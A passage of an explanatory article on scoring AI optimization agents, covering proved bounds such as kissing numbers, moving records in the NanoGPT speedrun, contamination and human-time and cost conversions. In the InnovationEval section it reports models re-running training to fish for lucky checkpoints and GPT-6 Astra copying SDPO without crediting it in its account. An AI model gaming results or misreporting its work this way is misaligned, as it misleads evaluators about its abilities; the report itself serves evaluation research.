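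Planted problems give exact headroom, but they may be unlike the problems people need solved, so a lead on them may not carry over to other work. An agent that guesses that the pieces fit perfectly can limit its search to perfect fits, which a real set of parts rarely allows. The designers of BBOB, a standard set of synthetic functions, also know where each function has its lowest point. In *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared an agent with the conventional optimizer TuRBO on BBOB and on more realistic tasks. The agent beat TuRBO on BBOB, 0.661 to 0.592, but lost on database tuning, 0.525 to 0.660.

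A grader can also estimate the optimum from many independent attempts. Suppose an agent writes 40 sales programs from scratch, and the two fastest take 20.0 and 20.5 seconds. If results are spread evenly just above the best possible time, the gap between that time and the fastest result is, on average, the same as the gap between the two fastest results, so the estimate is 19.5 seconds. But under the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10.5 to 20 seconds, which covers nearly all the remaining headroom. Fitting a curve to more of the results can narrow the interval if the curve has the right shape.

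The larger problem is that the estimate describes what this agent's methods tend to reach, and more runs don't fix that. If all 40 attempts sort the sales records before adding them up, their times may cluster just above the fastest time possible for a program that sorts. An agent that avoids sorting can easily beat the estimated optimum.

### Kissing spheres in 11 dimensions

The kissing number problem in geometry shows how far apart the best known result and the proved bound can be. The *kissing number* is the largest number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, since six coins fit around one coin on a flat table, and in three dimensions it is 12. Mathematicians know the exact number only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24.

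The kissing number record in 11 dimensions stood at 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University, raised it to 592 (HIIT's *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds*). In 2025 AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's coding agent, found an arrangement of 593. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform where agents publish their solutions and build on one another's work, and where they reached 594 and then 604. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) announced records in 19 other dimensions and still gave 604 for dimension 11.

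The proved upper bound is 868, according to the updated table in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions* (Cohn and Li, 2024). It comes from a relaxation like the bakery's. The balls touch at points on a sphere, and the angles between those points must satisfy certain inequalities. A mathematician keeps the inequalities, drops the requirement that the points exist, and calculates how many points the inequalities would allow. The simplest version considers pairs of points and is a linear program. Most later improvements came from considering three points at a time, as *Conic optimization for extremal geometry* (2025) explains, and further progress seems to require larger groups, which take more computation.

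The same kind of proof can be exact in one case and loose in another. In dimensions 8 and 24, the linear program gives 240 and 196,560, which known arrangements achieve, so those problems are closed. In dimension 11, nobody knows whether the remaining gap of 264 reflects missing arrangements or a weak proof. With Ganzhinov's 592 as the reference, the headroom closed depends almost entirely on the answer:

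| If the true maximum were | AlphaEvolve's 593 | EinsteinArena's 604 |
|---|---|---|
| 868 (the proved bound) | 0.4% | 4.3% |
| 620 | 3.6% | 43% |
| 604 | 8.3% | 100% |

Only the first row uses a proven limit, and its scores for two very different achievements are within four percentage points of each other. The solution that scored 4.3% may be the best possible.

### Why past progress is weak evidence

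When the bound is loose, a record that has stood for decades may still leave room for improvement. In the kissing problem, the records for dimensions 17 to 21 dated from 1967 until Cohn and Li beat all five, by between 256 and 2,048 balls. They changed signs in the coordinates of known arrangements, which opened up space for more balls. They see no reason to think that their 17-dimensional arrangement is optimal either.

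Other old records cannot be improved. In 1979 Walter Trump packed 11 unit squares into a larger square with sides of about 3.877. The Squares Project's *11 Unit Squares in a Square* lists that packing as proved optimal, so an agent set to improve it could not have succeeded. In 16 dimensions, the kissing record of 4,320 has stood for more than six decades without a proof that it is optimal. *Latin cubes of order 4 and 4320-point quaternionic constructions in R^16* (2026) shows that billions of geometrically different arrangements reach 4,320. The paper cautions that their abundance doesn't imply a larger arrangement exists, and each of the new ones is jammed.

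A recent run of improvements is no better a guide to how much room is left. The step from 593 to 604 proves that 593 could be improved, but not whether 604 can be. Progress had also nearly stopped before the last four balls were added. The agents' method reached 600 fairly easily, but it got to 604 only after an agent noticed that all the arrangements from 594 to 600 shared 496 points and searched a wider class of coordinates. Yang and colleagues report the same pattern in their work, where arrangements that seemed full in one mathematical description had room left in another. A grader who extrapolates from past records assumes either that no such change of description is coming or that changes will keep coming at the same rate.

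### How headroom scores fail

A loose bound compresses the scores on its own task, and it can also change the overall ranking. Suppose the best proven limit on Task B were 10,000 points instead of 1,700. X would then score 0.009 on that task, Y 0 and Z −0.006, so Task B would hardly affect the average. Z would overtake Y, 0.37 to 0.31, even though no agent's result had changed. Any bound on Task B above 1,900 points puts Z first. A benchmark that averages headroom closed therefore gives the least weight to the tasks whose limits people understand least.

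Bounds also improve. In 1992 the proved limit in dimension 11 was 915, so an arrangement of 604 would have closed 3.7% of the headroom instead of 4.3%. The grader should publish the raw results and the version of each bound so anyone can recompute old scores. Atrex-Bench, the benchmark in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), attaches a versioned roofline to each problem.

A guessed ceiling, like those that Cole and colleagues set just beyond the best known result, keeps scores well spread out, but it doesn't guarantee that no result can beat it. A result that beats a proved bound points to an error. If a result beats a guess, the guess was probably too low, and capping the score at 1 would discard a discovery. Graders should therefore label each limit as proved, calculated under stated assumptions (like most rooflines) or guessed, and should not cap scores measured against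 guesses.

Gains get harder to find, so equal shares of headroom can also take very different amounts of work, and a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that four-fifths of the work is done. On Task A, going from 50 seconds to 40 closes a quarter of the headroom, and so does going from 20 to 10, which may not be possible. In the Amazon run, between 73% and 85% of the total rise in score on each group of problems came in the first 15% of the time. The small late gains still decided many of the rankings on individual problems.

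### When every human reference has fallen

Despite these faults, headroom closed has an advantage over any human reference, because agents can't overtake a correct bound. *KernelShift* (2026) compares agents with expert-written kernels from several software libraries, on processors that include Amazon's Graviton3. The expert kernels from two of the libraries, ncnn and llama.cpp, reached only 7–8% of the hardware limit, and leading agents reached two to three times as much. A score against those kernels would show that the agents were faster, but not that they were still reaching less than a quarter of the possible speed. Kernels from a third library, KleidiAI, reached 43% and stayed ahead of every agent, so higher shares are attainable on at least some kernels.

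Scores remain comparable as agents improve. If a later agent brings the sales program to 15 seconds, it will have closed 0.875 of the headroom, and Y's score will still be 0.625. Scores will bunch near 1 only when little improvement is left to make on the task. Lin and colleagues plan for this by closing a problem to new submissions once its baseline approaches the limit.

The method works best where the task fixes the calculation, as with kernels, or has a precise mathematical form, as with routes and packings. It works poorly where the agent can choose the calculation, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. A grader could calculate how fast eight processors can run a given training program, but agents can invent programs that need less arithmetic, and nobody knows the minimum needed. The only safe bound might be the time needed to read some of the data, which is far too loose to distinguish between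 agents' results.

On prediction tasks, a language model's error can't fall below the unpredictability of the text, and a classifier can't reliably predict labels that people assigned inconsistently, but no one can calculate either limit exactly. Zero error is a valid bound in both cases, but a grader can learn almost nothing from it about how much improvement is left. When people judge the result, as with an essay or a research plan, there may be no mathematical limit to calculate. On such tasks, graders usually fall back on the best known result, which the next good agent may beat.

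## Updating the baseline as records fall

On a task without a useful bound, the best known result is often the strongest baseline a grader has, but it becomes outdated once someone beats it. The grader can then use the new record as the reference, give it to agents as their starting solution, or compare agents with an automatic optimizer and run that optimizer for longer when agents beat it.

### The best known result as the reference

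On the two example tasks, the best known results are Agent Z's 20 seconds and Agent X's 1,575 points. If these results replace the expert's as references, a score of 1 means matching the record. Agent Y's score on Task A becomes (25 − 100) / (20 − 100), or 0.94.

| | Task A | Task B | Average | Average against the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.075 |
| Agent Y | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1.25 |
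| Agent Z | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.25 |

Y and Z were tied when scored against the expert, and now Y leads, though no agent has changed. The record on Task A is 1.6 times the engineer's gain, while the record on Task B is only 1.15 times the expert's, so the update lowers Z's score more than Y's. Z has fallen behind partly because of a record it set itself. If the grader had updated only the contest's baseline, Z would lead by 1.19 to 1.18.

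Scores published on different dates are also hard to compare. Suppose another agent cuts the program's runtime to 15 seconds and the grader moves the reference again. A new agent with 24 seconds and 1,500 points now averages 0.882. That is lower than Y's published score of 0.904, even though the new agent is a second faster on Task A and ties Y on Task B.

Old scores are easy to convert as long as the starting solution stays the same. Moving the Task A reference from 20 seconds to 15 multiplies every score on that task by 80/85. But converting an average requires the separate task scores, and capping scores at the engineer's 50 seconds erases the difference between Y and Z.

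Operations researchers have long worked with moving records. They share standard routing and scheduling problems and keep public tables of the best known solution to each, often marking those that someone has proved optimal. A new method's result is usually reported as a percentage gap:

gap = 100 × (cost − best known cost) / best known cost

A delivery plan that costs $10,200 has a gap of 2% if the best known plan costs $10,000. If someone then finds a plan for $9,900, the gap grows to 3%, and a paper that reported 2% is out of date. Readers can correct the figure if the paper also gave the plan's cost. They can also check the new record, since a computer can add up the cost of a plan in almost no time. Checking a record for a program's running time is harder, because someone has to run the program again on a comparable machine.

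### An optimizer that anyone can run again

A grader has more control over an automatic optimizer than over a public record. AgenticBBO-Bench, the benchmark on which Chen and colleagues compared an agent with TuRBO, uses an automatic optimizer as a reference for tasks such as tuning a database or placing components on a chip. The agent proposes a set of values and the benchmark returns the resulting objective value, up to a fixed number of times. The optimizer gets the same initial results and the same number of tests. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses the model to choose the next test.

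Let *g* be the agent's improvement over the best initial result, divided by the optimizer's improvement. When nobody knows the optimum, a result's quality is

- 0.6 × *g*, up to the optimizer's result
- 1 − 0.4 × *e*<sup>−1.5(*g* − 1)</sup>, beyond it

An agent that matches the optimizer gets 0.6, one that improves twice as much gets 0.91, and one that improves three times as much gets 0.98. The factor of 1.5 gives the two parts of the curve the same slope where they meet, so the credit for a small improvement doesn't change suddenly at the optimizer's result. The final score is a weighted average, with 70% for the quality of the best result so far, averaged over the run, and 30% for the quality at the end.

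The formula doesn't use any agent's result, so a new agent can't change an old agent's score the way it can when the reference is the best known result. The reference is also still useful for current models. Of the seven models in the benchmark's final comparison, only GPT-6 Astra beat the optimizer on all five tasks, and its lead on chip placement was small (0.534 to 0.531).

The curve flattens once agents are far ahead. Suppose a tuner that adjusts the sales program's settings gets it from 100 seconds to 80 in a short run and to 40 in a much longer one. The same formula then gives the three agents these scores for quality:

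| The tuner's result | X (50 seconds) | Y (25 seconds) | Z (20 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds, short run | 0.958 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
| 40 seconds, long run | 0.500 | 0.725 | 0.757 |

Y and Z are almost indistinguishable when measured against the short run. The longer run separates them again, and it requires some computing but no hiring. Chen and colleagues give the optimizer the same number of tests as the agent, which makes the comparison fair, but a grader who mainly wants a stronger reference can give the optimizer more.

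More computing time helps only while the optimizer can still find something better. If the best possible settings give a runtime of 40 seconds, the tuner will stay at 40 however long it runs, because it can't write a new algorithm. The grader then needs a different optimizer or a record that someone reached by other means.

### The history of the NanoGPT speedrun

In the NanoGPT speedrun, the baseline changes with every new record, because each contributor starts from the current record program and tries to make it faster. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

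METR used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help classify each record by where its main idea came from.

| Source of the idea | Example | Combined speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Imported: an existing technique or library, applied directly | FlexAttention, a new library feature for the part of the model that relates words to one another | 6.7 times |
| Adapted: existing work with significant changes | A pattern of connections between layers, taken from image models | 3.0 times |
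| Invented: an idea that originated in the speedrun | Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training | 1.6 times |

These speedups multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. On a log scale, imported ideas account for about 55% of the progress, adapted ones for 32% and invented ones for 14%. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, which mostly brought the program up to date with published research. A third of the later records were inventions. Muon was later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, so a record's speedup can understate its importance.

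A 10% gain over an early record is much weaker evidence of an agent's ability than a 10% gain over a late one. An agent that starts from an early record can make large improvements by applying techniques that researchers already know, while an agent that starts from a late record has to look for improvements that dozens of contributors missed.

Four of the 77 records each credit an AI agent and a human contributor. The agents were the specialized systems Hiverge, Locus, Aster and Station. METR judged all four contributions to be shallow or moderate in depth, and none was an invention, but recent human records often look similar. Station also found a bug that people had missed for months, which made the program ignore one of its settings. Nobody outside the teams knows how much compute the agents used, how often they failed, or how closely people directed them. The public history contains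 only successes, so it can't show whether people or agents succeed more often.

Records continued to fall after March, and by October 2026 the best time was 39.9 seconds. That month, Brunborg (2026) cut it to 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling* by giving the model hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words or parts of words. Brunborg calls this a larger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined. That is true if improvement is measured as a ratio, since the earlier records made the time 5.4 times shorter, from 214.2 seconds to 39.9, and the new one made it 6.0 times shorter. It is not true in seconds, since the earlier records saved 174 seconds and the new one saved 33.

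A single jump like this can greatly change a score that depends on the record. In METR's study, Claude Opus 4.8 saved 1.3 seconds, which was 2.8% of the distance from its starting program to the 39.9-second record and is 1.6% of the distance to Brunborg's record. The jump was also hard to predict from earlier progress, because no single record between the 19th record and April 2026 had cut the time by more than 8%.

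The baseline can also get worse. When the speedrun changed its timing method, the 21st record went from 176 seconds to 179.8, and a newer version of PyTorch raised it to 180.8. The next three records cut the time to 178 seconds. Each was a real improvement in the Brunborg list, but comparing 178 with the original 176 would make the program seem to have got slower.

### Choosing the starting record

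A grader can take any program from such a history and ask an agent to improve it. A late record may already contain the changes that agents are best at finding, which would leave a new agent less to gain. The 78th record, for example, where METR started its main runs, includes Station's work from the 72nd. But the successors of an early record are public and may be in the model's training data, and an agent that recalls them can improve the program without discovering anything. This problem is called *contamination*.

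The gain from remembering past changes can easily be much larger than a real gain. The ten changes after the re-timed 21st record cut the speedrun from 180.8 seconds to 159.4. An agent that started at 180.8 and remembered all ten could cut the time by 12%, while Opus 4.8's confirmed gain, starting from the 78th record, was about 1.5%.

METR's contaminated runs started from the 12th record, a program from November 2024 that takes about five minutes. Opus 4.7 set out to apply known improvements, including two from the 14th and 19th records. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could both name several of the later records. GPT-5.5 didn't mention any records while working, but it made changes very similar to those in the 18th, 22nd and 24th. METR couldn't tell whether it remembered them or found them independently, since a good engineer might try the same things.

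The 78th record dates from March 2026, after the training data of every tested model except Opus 4.8 had ended. Opus 4.8's data ran to May, so METR had to rely on asking the model about later records. It named none, which makes direct copying less likely, but a model may use something it can't or doesn't name. Even a model that has never seen a later record may have read the research paper that the record's idea came from.

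An agent may do much better starting from the 12th record than from the 78th because of contamination or simply because the early program was easier to improve, and comparing the two results doesn't show which. A company may also have trained its model on the task itself. METR notes that OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train on the speedrun.

An agent without internet access can't look up the answers, but it can still remember them. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes 153 runs by 18 models on a branch of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Agents in the company's earlier tests had struggled to come up with new ideas, possibly because they concentrated on existing submissions, so this time the company blocked all internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients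 resembled published ones.

### The share of a known improvement

When later records exist, a grader can use them to judge how much an agent achieved from an earlier one. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, made 19 tasks from the speedrun's first 21 records. Each task gives the agent one record program and compares its result with the next record. They left out one step that came entirely from upgrading PyTorch. The score is the *fraction of speedup recovered*:

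fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − next record)

The fraction of the speedup recovered is the normalized score with the old record as the starting solution and the next record as the reference. If the records are 200 and 190 seconds and the agent reaches 194, it has recovered 0.6 of the speedup. Zhao and colleagues reran every human record on the same type of machine as the agents' programs, so differences in hardware don't count as progress.

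The agent can also receive hints as pseudocode, a description in words, or a summary written like a short research paper. With hints, the task tests whether the agent can carry out a known idea, and contamination matters less because the hints already reveal that idea. Without hints, the agent has to find an improvement itself. Models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, struggled to reproduce the human gains even with detailed hints.

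The fraction is sensitive to the size of the human step. One record cut the time from 204 seconds to 188.5, and another cut it from 179.5 to 176, so an agent that saves 3.5 seconds scores 0.23 on the first task and 1.00 on the second. The problem is worse for later records, which the benchmark doesn't include. One of them saved 0.3 seconds, so an agent that saved 3 seconds from the same start would score 10, and a timing error of 0.3 seconds would change the score by a full point. Comparing the agent with a record several steps ahead makes the denominator larger and the score steadier.

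Prime Intellect measures agents against such a longer gap, from a starting program that needs 3,290 training steps to the human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5's best program needs 2,726, so it closed 564 of the 690 steps, or 81.7%. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports that Claude Opus 5 came second with 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed only 8.1%.

The score also depends on the budget. Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap after 24 hours and needed 8.7 days to reach 81.7%. Most models got several attempts, and Prime Intellect continued the most promising one, so the figures come from a good run rather than a typical one.

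Both ends of the gap also need the same standard of proof. The speedrun's organizers had accepted the starting program at 3,250 steps. Prime Intellect required a slightly lower average error over eight runs, to make success by luck very unlikely. Under that rule, the same program needed 3,290 steps. The human figure of 2,600 was a claim that the organizers hadn't yet accepted. If the program behind it also needed 40 more steps under the stricter rule, Fable 5's share would be 87%.

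### InnovationEval and a paper the model hasn't read

Epoch AI's InnovationEval applies the same idea to a research paper. The grader chooses a paper that appeared too late to be in the model's training data, gives the model the paper's starting point and measures how much of the paper's gain it achieves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first test, which used a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one.

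On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of its apparent progress came from repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky ones. Comparing the methods at similar training times and counting only the gain from the method itself reduced Sol's share to 15%. Even that seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. It also repeated runs, and wrote in its log that the purpose was "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model).

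By the time Epoch AI finished the test, newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. Astra didn't mention SDPO in its account of the method, but it had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given. A grader who read only that account could have mistaken the result for a discovery. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments.

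No model matched the original paper's result, even when the paper was in its training data or given to it directly. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out remain bottlenecks. But the evidence comes from a single paper, and the same pattern would appear if the method were unusually hard to implement.

InnovationEval avoids contamination by using recent papers, but each paper is useful for only one or two generations of models. Epoch AI plans to expand and repeat the test. Each new paper will bring a new reference, and 15% of its gain may be much harder or easier to achieve than 15% of SDPO's. To compare two generations of models, the grader would need to run an older model on the new paper too, which is possible only if that model is still available.

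### How to update without losing the old scores

A grader who expects records to fall can prepare for it from the start:

1. *Keep the old anchors.* The expert's 50 seconds stays in the records with its date and the conditions under which the engineer worked, as with the dated anchors that Dong and colleagues recommend. The new reference is an addition.
2. *Check a record before adopting it.* A lucky timing would make the reference too strong for everyone. If a program that really takes 50 seconds had entered the table at 43.8, an agent that matched it would score 0.89 instead of 1.
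3. *Store the solutions as well as the scores.* The grader needs the programs, their inputs and the software they ran on. When the machine or the timing method changes, the grader can then run the old programs again, as the speedrun did with its 21st record.
4. *Re-score past agents.* If only the reference has changed, this takes arithmetic. If the starting solution has changed, the old agents have to attempt the task again, because nobody can calculate what they would have done from a different program.
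5. *Publish numbered versions on a schedule.* A new version every few months, with all references updated together, is easier to follow than a reference that changes whenever somebody sets a record.

Publishing stored solutions may put them in the next models' training data. To avoid this, the grader can keep recent solutions private and publish a hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. Anyone who later receives the file can use the hash to confirm that it hasn't changed.

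With these records, the earlier confusion over the newcomer disappears. The table gives average scores under three versions of the benchmark.

| Version | References | X | Y | Z | Newcomer (24 seconds, 1,500 points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 seconds, 1,500 points | 1.075 | 1.250 | 1.250 | 1.260 |
| 2 | 20 seconds, 1,575 points | 0.813 | 0.904 | 0.891 | 0.910 |
| 3 | 15 seconds, 1,575 points | 0.794 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.882 |

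Within each row, the newcomer correctly scores slightly higher than Y. The false result came from comparing the newcomer's version 3 score of 0.882 with Y's version 2 score of 0.904.

When agents start each version from the latest record, the grader can still link the versions by multiplying speedups. The sales program went from 100 seconds to 50, then 25, then 20, so the speedups of 2, 2 and 1.25 multiply to 5. Errors also accumulate, because each step's timing is noisy and records are more likely than other results to have been lucky. Running the first and last programs side by side is a good check if the first still runs on current machines.

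### After agents hold the records

Once agents set the records, a score against the best known result measures an agent's distance from the frontier. If every new leading agent breaks the record and its result becomes the next reference, each will score 1 on release. A chart of those scores would be flat even if the program's running time had fallen from 20 seconds to 15 and then to 12. The score won't saturate, but to show progress over time, the grader also has to report results against a fixed anchor.

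Some users still want to know how far an agent is from the frontier. A company that already has Z's 20-second program gains nothing from an agent that can write another like it. That agent scores 1 against the record if it starts from the original 100-second program and reaches 20 seconds, but 0 if it starts from Z's program and finds no improvement. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how much of the known progress the agent can reproduce, while the second shows that it has added nothing new.

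Equal percentage gains over a record don't necessarily reflect equal ability either. An agent that cut Brunborg's 6.7-second record by 0.1 seconds would improve it by 1.5%, about the same percentage that Opus 4.8 gained starting from the 78th record. But the two programs differ, as do the improvements left to find in them, so the percentages don't show which gain was harder. To judge that, a grader needs to know how much each improvement would have cost to get another way, such as by paying people to find it.

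## Converting scores into human time and money

What an improvement would cost people can differ greatly from its size. Suppose the company pays several engineers to work on the sales program well beyond eight hours and records the typical running time along the way:

| Hours of work | 0 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running time (seconds) | 100 | 70 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 20 |

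An engineer needs 8 hours to match Agent X's 50 seconds, 40 hours to match Y's 25 and 80 hours to match Z's 20. On the linear score against the expert, Z led Y by only 1.60 to 1.50, yet an engineer needs twice as long to match Z. At $100 an hour, matching Y costs $4,000 and matching Z costs $8,000.

This conversion gives every task the same unit and accounts for gains getting harder to find, which a count of seconds saved does not. In the contest, an expert might need 24 hours to match X, 8 to match Y and 6 to match Z. But the curve covers only the results the engineers reached before they stopped. If a new agent reaches 15 seconds, the grader knows only that an expert would need more than 80 hours to match it.

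### Thresholds in human hours

A full curve is expensive to measure, so graders often measure one point on it. They find the result that people reach in a set time, such as eight hours, and pass any agent that matches it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) explains how METR calculates its time horizon from passes like these.

Each task has a length *t*, usually the average time that successful people took. Where a task produces a graded result, Kwa and colleagues turn it into a pass or a fail. For most of the longer software tasks, the threshold is the target that the human participants were trying to reach. The seven RE-Bench tasks all count as eight hours long, and their threshold is the average score of human attempts that lasted seven to nine hours. Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fit this curve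 to its passes:

probability of passing = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)</sup>)

When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the agent's time horizon. The other fitted number, *β*, sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. An agent that passes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of two hours, and the same curve gives it a 6% chance on an eight-hour task. Because the agent fails half the tasks at its horizon, the tasks it can do reliably are shorter. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% made the models' horizons four to six times shorter.

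Like any pass mark, these thresholds don't measure how far a result exceeds them. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies to 30 times its original speed. An agent that reaches 300 times gets the same pass as one that reaches 31. On the sales program, X, Y and Z all pass an eight-hour threshold, although Z's result is worth ten times as many hours as X's.

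Locating *h* on the curve also requires some failures, and these became scarce as models came close to solving all of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less and that METR needed much longer ones.

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed people fixing problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those rates, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take a maintainer about 27 to 96 minutes. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'.

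AI developers use similar thresholds in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. According to METR's (2026) survey of ways to measure agents, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers a series of AI research tasks, each with a score that a person reached after a specific time, such as 8 or 40 hours. A model can pass by beating that score. The system cards for Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also use thresholds based on human time.

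Passing such thresholds doesn't mean a model can do an engineer's job. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model was still well below its human engineers at automated AI research. Unlike an optimization task, much of research comes without an objective or a way to measure it.

If the grader has the whole human curve, it doesn't need a threshold and can look up how long people take to reach the agent's exact result, as in the table of engineers' hours. METR calls this a continuous time horizon and considers it much more statistically efficient than a threshold, so it takes fewer runs to tell two models apart. A threshold is still reasonable when the grader can measure only one point, or when progress on the task comes in a single jump.

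### Counting what the agent costs

Human hours measure what a result is worth but leave out what the agent spent to get it. If Z's 20-second program took $20,000 of computing to produce, the company would have done better to pay an engineer $8,000. The philosopher Toby Ord raises this problem for the time-horizon trend. If agents complete tasks three times as long each year and their costs also triple, they stay equally competitive with people. If their costs grow faster, they become less competitive even as their horizons lengthen.

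In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that counts both costs, the *expenditure horizon*. It is the budget at which an agent makes the same improvement that people would make for the same money. To find it, the grader plots improvement against spending, with one curve for people and one for the agent. Human spending is the cost of people's work, while agent spending includes the use of the model and the experiments it runs. If the agent's curve starts higher and the human curve later overtakes it, the horizon is the budget at which they cross. If *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) and *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) are what an agent and a person achieve with *x* dollars, the horizon is the largest *x* for which *s*<sub>A</sub>(*x*) ≥ *s*<sub>H</sub>(*x*).

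METR prefers dollars to hours because a laboratory dividing its budget between people and agents needs to know what each dollar buys. Experiments can also be a large part of the cost of AI research, and the price of a graphics processor is awkward to express in hours of human work.

The method assumes that agents' returns diminish faster than people's. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that this is broadly true. On most tasks, an agent either does the job more cheaply than a person or can't do it at all. An agent therefore solves many problems cheaply, after which further spending achieves little.

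### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for this pattern. They compare an optimization task to an apple tree on which each apple is a possible improvement. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the low branches, while a person picks slowly and can reach every apple. If *λ* is the share of apples within the robot's reach,

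apples remaining = *λe*<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub> − *r*<sub>A</sub>*x*<sub>A</sub></sup> + (1 − *λ*)*e*<sup>−*r*<sub>H</sub>*x*<sub>H</sub></sup>

Here *x*<sub>H</sub> and *x*<sub>A</sub> are the amounts spent on people and on the agent, and *r*<sub>H</sub> and *r*<sub>A</sub> are the rates at which each finds the apples within reach. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can.

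Suppose that 30% of the apples are low and that the agent finds apples within its reach ten times as fast per dollar as a person does (*r*<sub>A</sub> = 1 and *r*<sub>H</sub> = 0.1 per $1,000). Working alone, each would pick these shares of the tree:

| Spending | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9.5% | 19.0% |
| $2,000 | 18.1% | 25.9% |
| $3,000 | 25.9% | 28.5% |
| $4,000 | 33.0% | 29.5% |
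| $10,000 | 63.2% | 30.0% |

The curves cross at about $3,430, which is the agent's expenditure horizon. The model also explains why running the agent twice doesn't double a company's gain. The agent picks 25.9% of the apples with the first $2,000 and only another 3.5% with the next $2,000, because few low apples are left.

The horizon therefore depends on who worked on the task before. Earlier human work removes the same proportion of low and high apples, so the horizon stays at $3,430. After $2,000 of work by the same agent, a person is better value from the first dollar, so the horizon falls to zero. A short horizon may mean that the agent is weak, or that an earlier agent has already found most of what this one could find. METR's starting program for the speedrun already included some changes made by AI.

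A company that could use both the agent and people would switch to people before the crossing, as soon as the next dollar would get more apples picked by them. In this example, that happens after about $1,350, when the agent has picked 22.2% of the apples. A person would have needed about $2,510 to pick as many. METR calls the difference, about $1,160, the *cost saving*. The cost saving measures the agent's economic value better than the horizon does, but METR finds it harder to explain and estimate. The two figures are close when an agent makes nearly all its progress at once and then stops.

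An agent can be worth a lot even if a company spends little on it. Cunningham shows that, at the most profitable level of spending, spending divided by the value produced equals the *elasticity*, the percentage by which value rises when spending rises by 1%. If 1% more spending adds only 0.1% more value, the company should stop increasing its spending when the agent costs a tenth of what its work is worth.

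The model leaves out that a person's discovery can create new work for the agent, as when a new algorithm brings new settings to tune. It also gives each agent a fixed ceiling, which doesn't quite match METR's data. On the NanoGPT speedrun, the newer AI models gained roughly the same amount each time their spending doubled, into the thousands of dollars. Those gains have no obvious ceiling, but each additional dollar adds less, so a person improving at a steady rate still overtakes the agent.

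### The price of 1% on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried the method on the speedrun. The public history shows the gain from each record but not how many hours of work it took, so METR had to estimate the human curve.

Two prolific contributors, when asked about six of their records, recalled spending 142 hours on them for a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. A one-line change based on an existing paper took 5 hours and gained 1.3%, or about 4 hours per 1%. Another record took 16 hours, mostly of tuning, and gained 0.3%, or about 53 hours per 1%. Much of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

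METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from its code, discussions and logs. The model's average was 10 hours per 1%, but its estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors' own. It estimated about 7 hours for one record whose contributor reported 40. METR therefore multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. The resulting estimate agrees with the interviews partly because METR adjusted it to fit them. The multiplier is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.07 to 2.62.

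METR thinks the true figure is probably higher. One contributor spent roughly another 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. That adds about 28 hours to each of that person's 18 records, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. The estimate also leaves out the work of the researchers whose papers inspired some of the changes. It omits computing costs, but these were only $3,000 to $4,000 per contributor for all their records.

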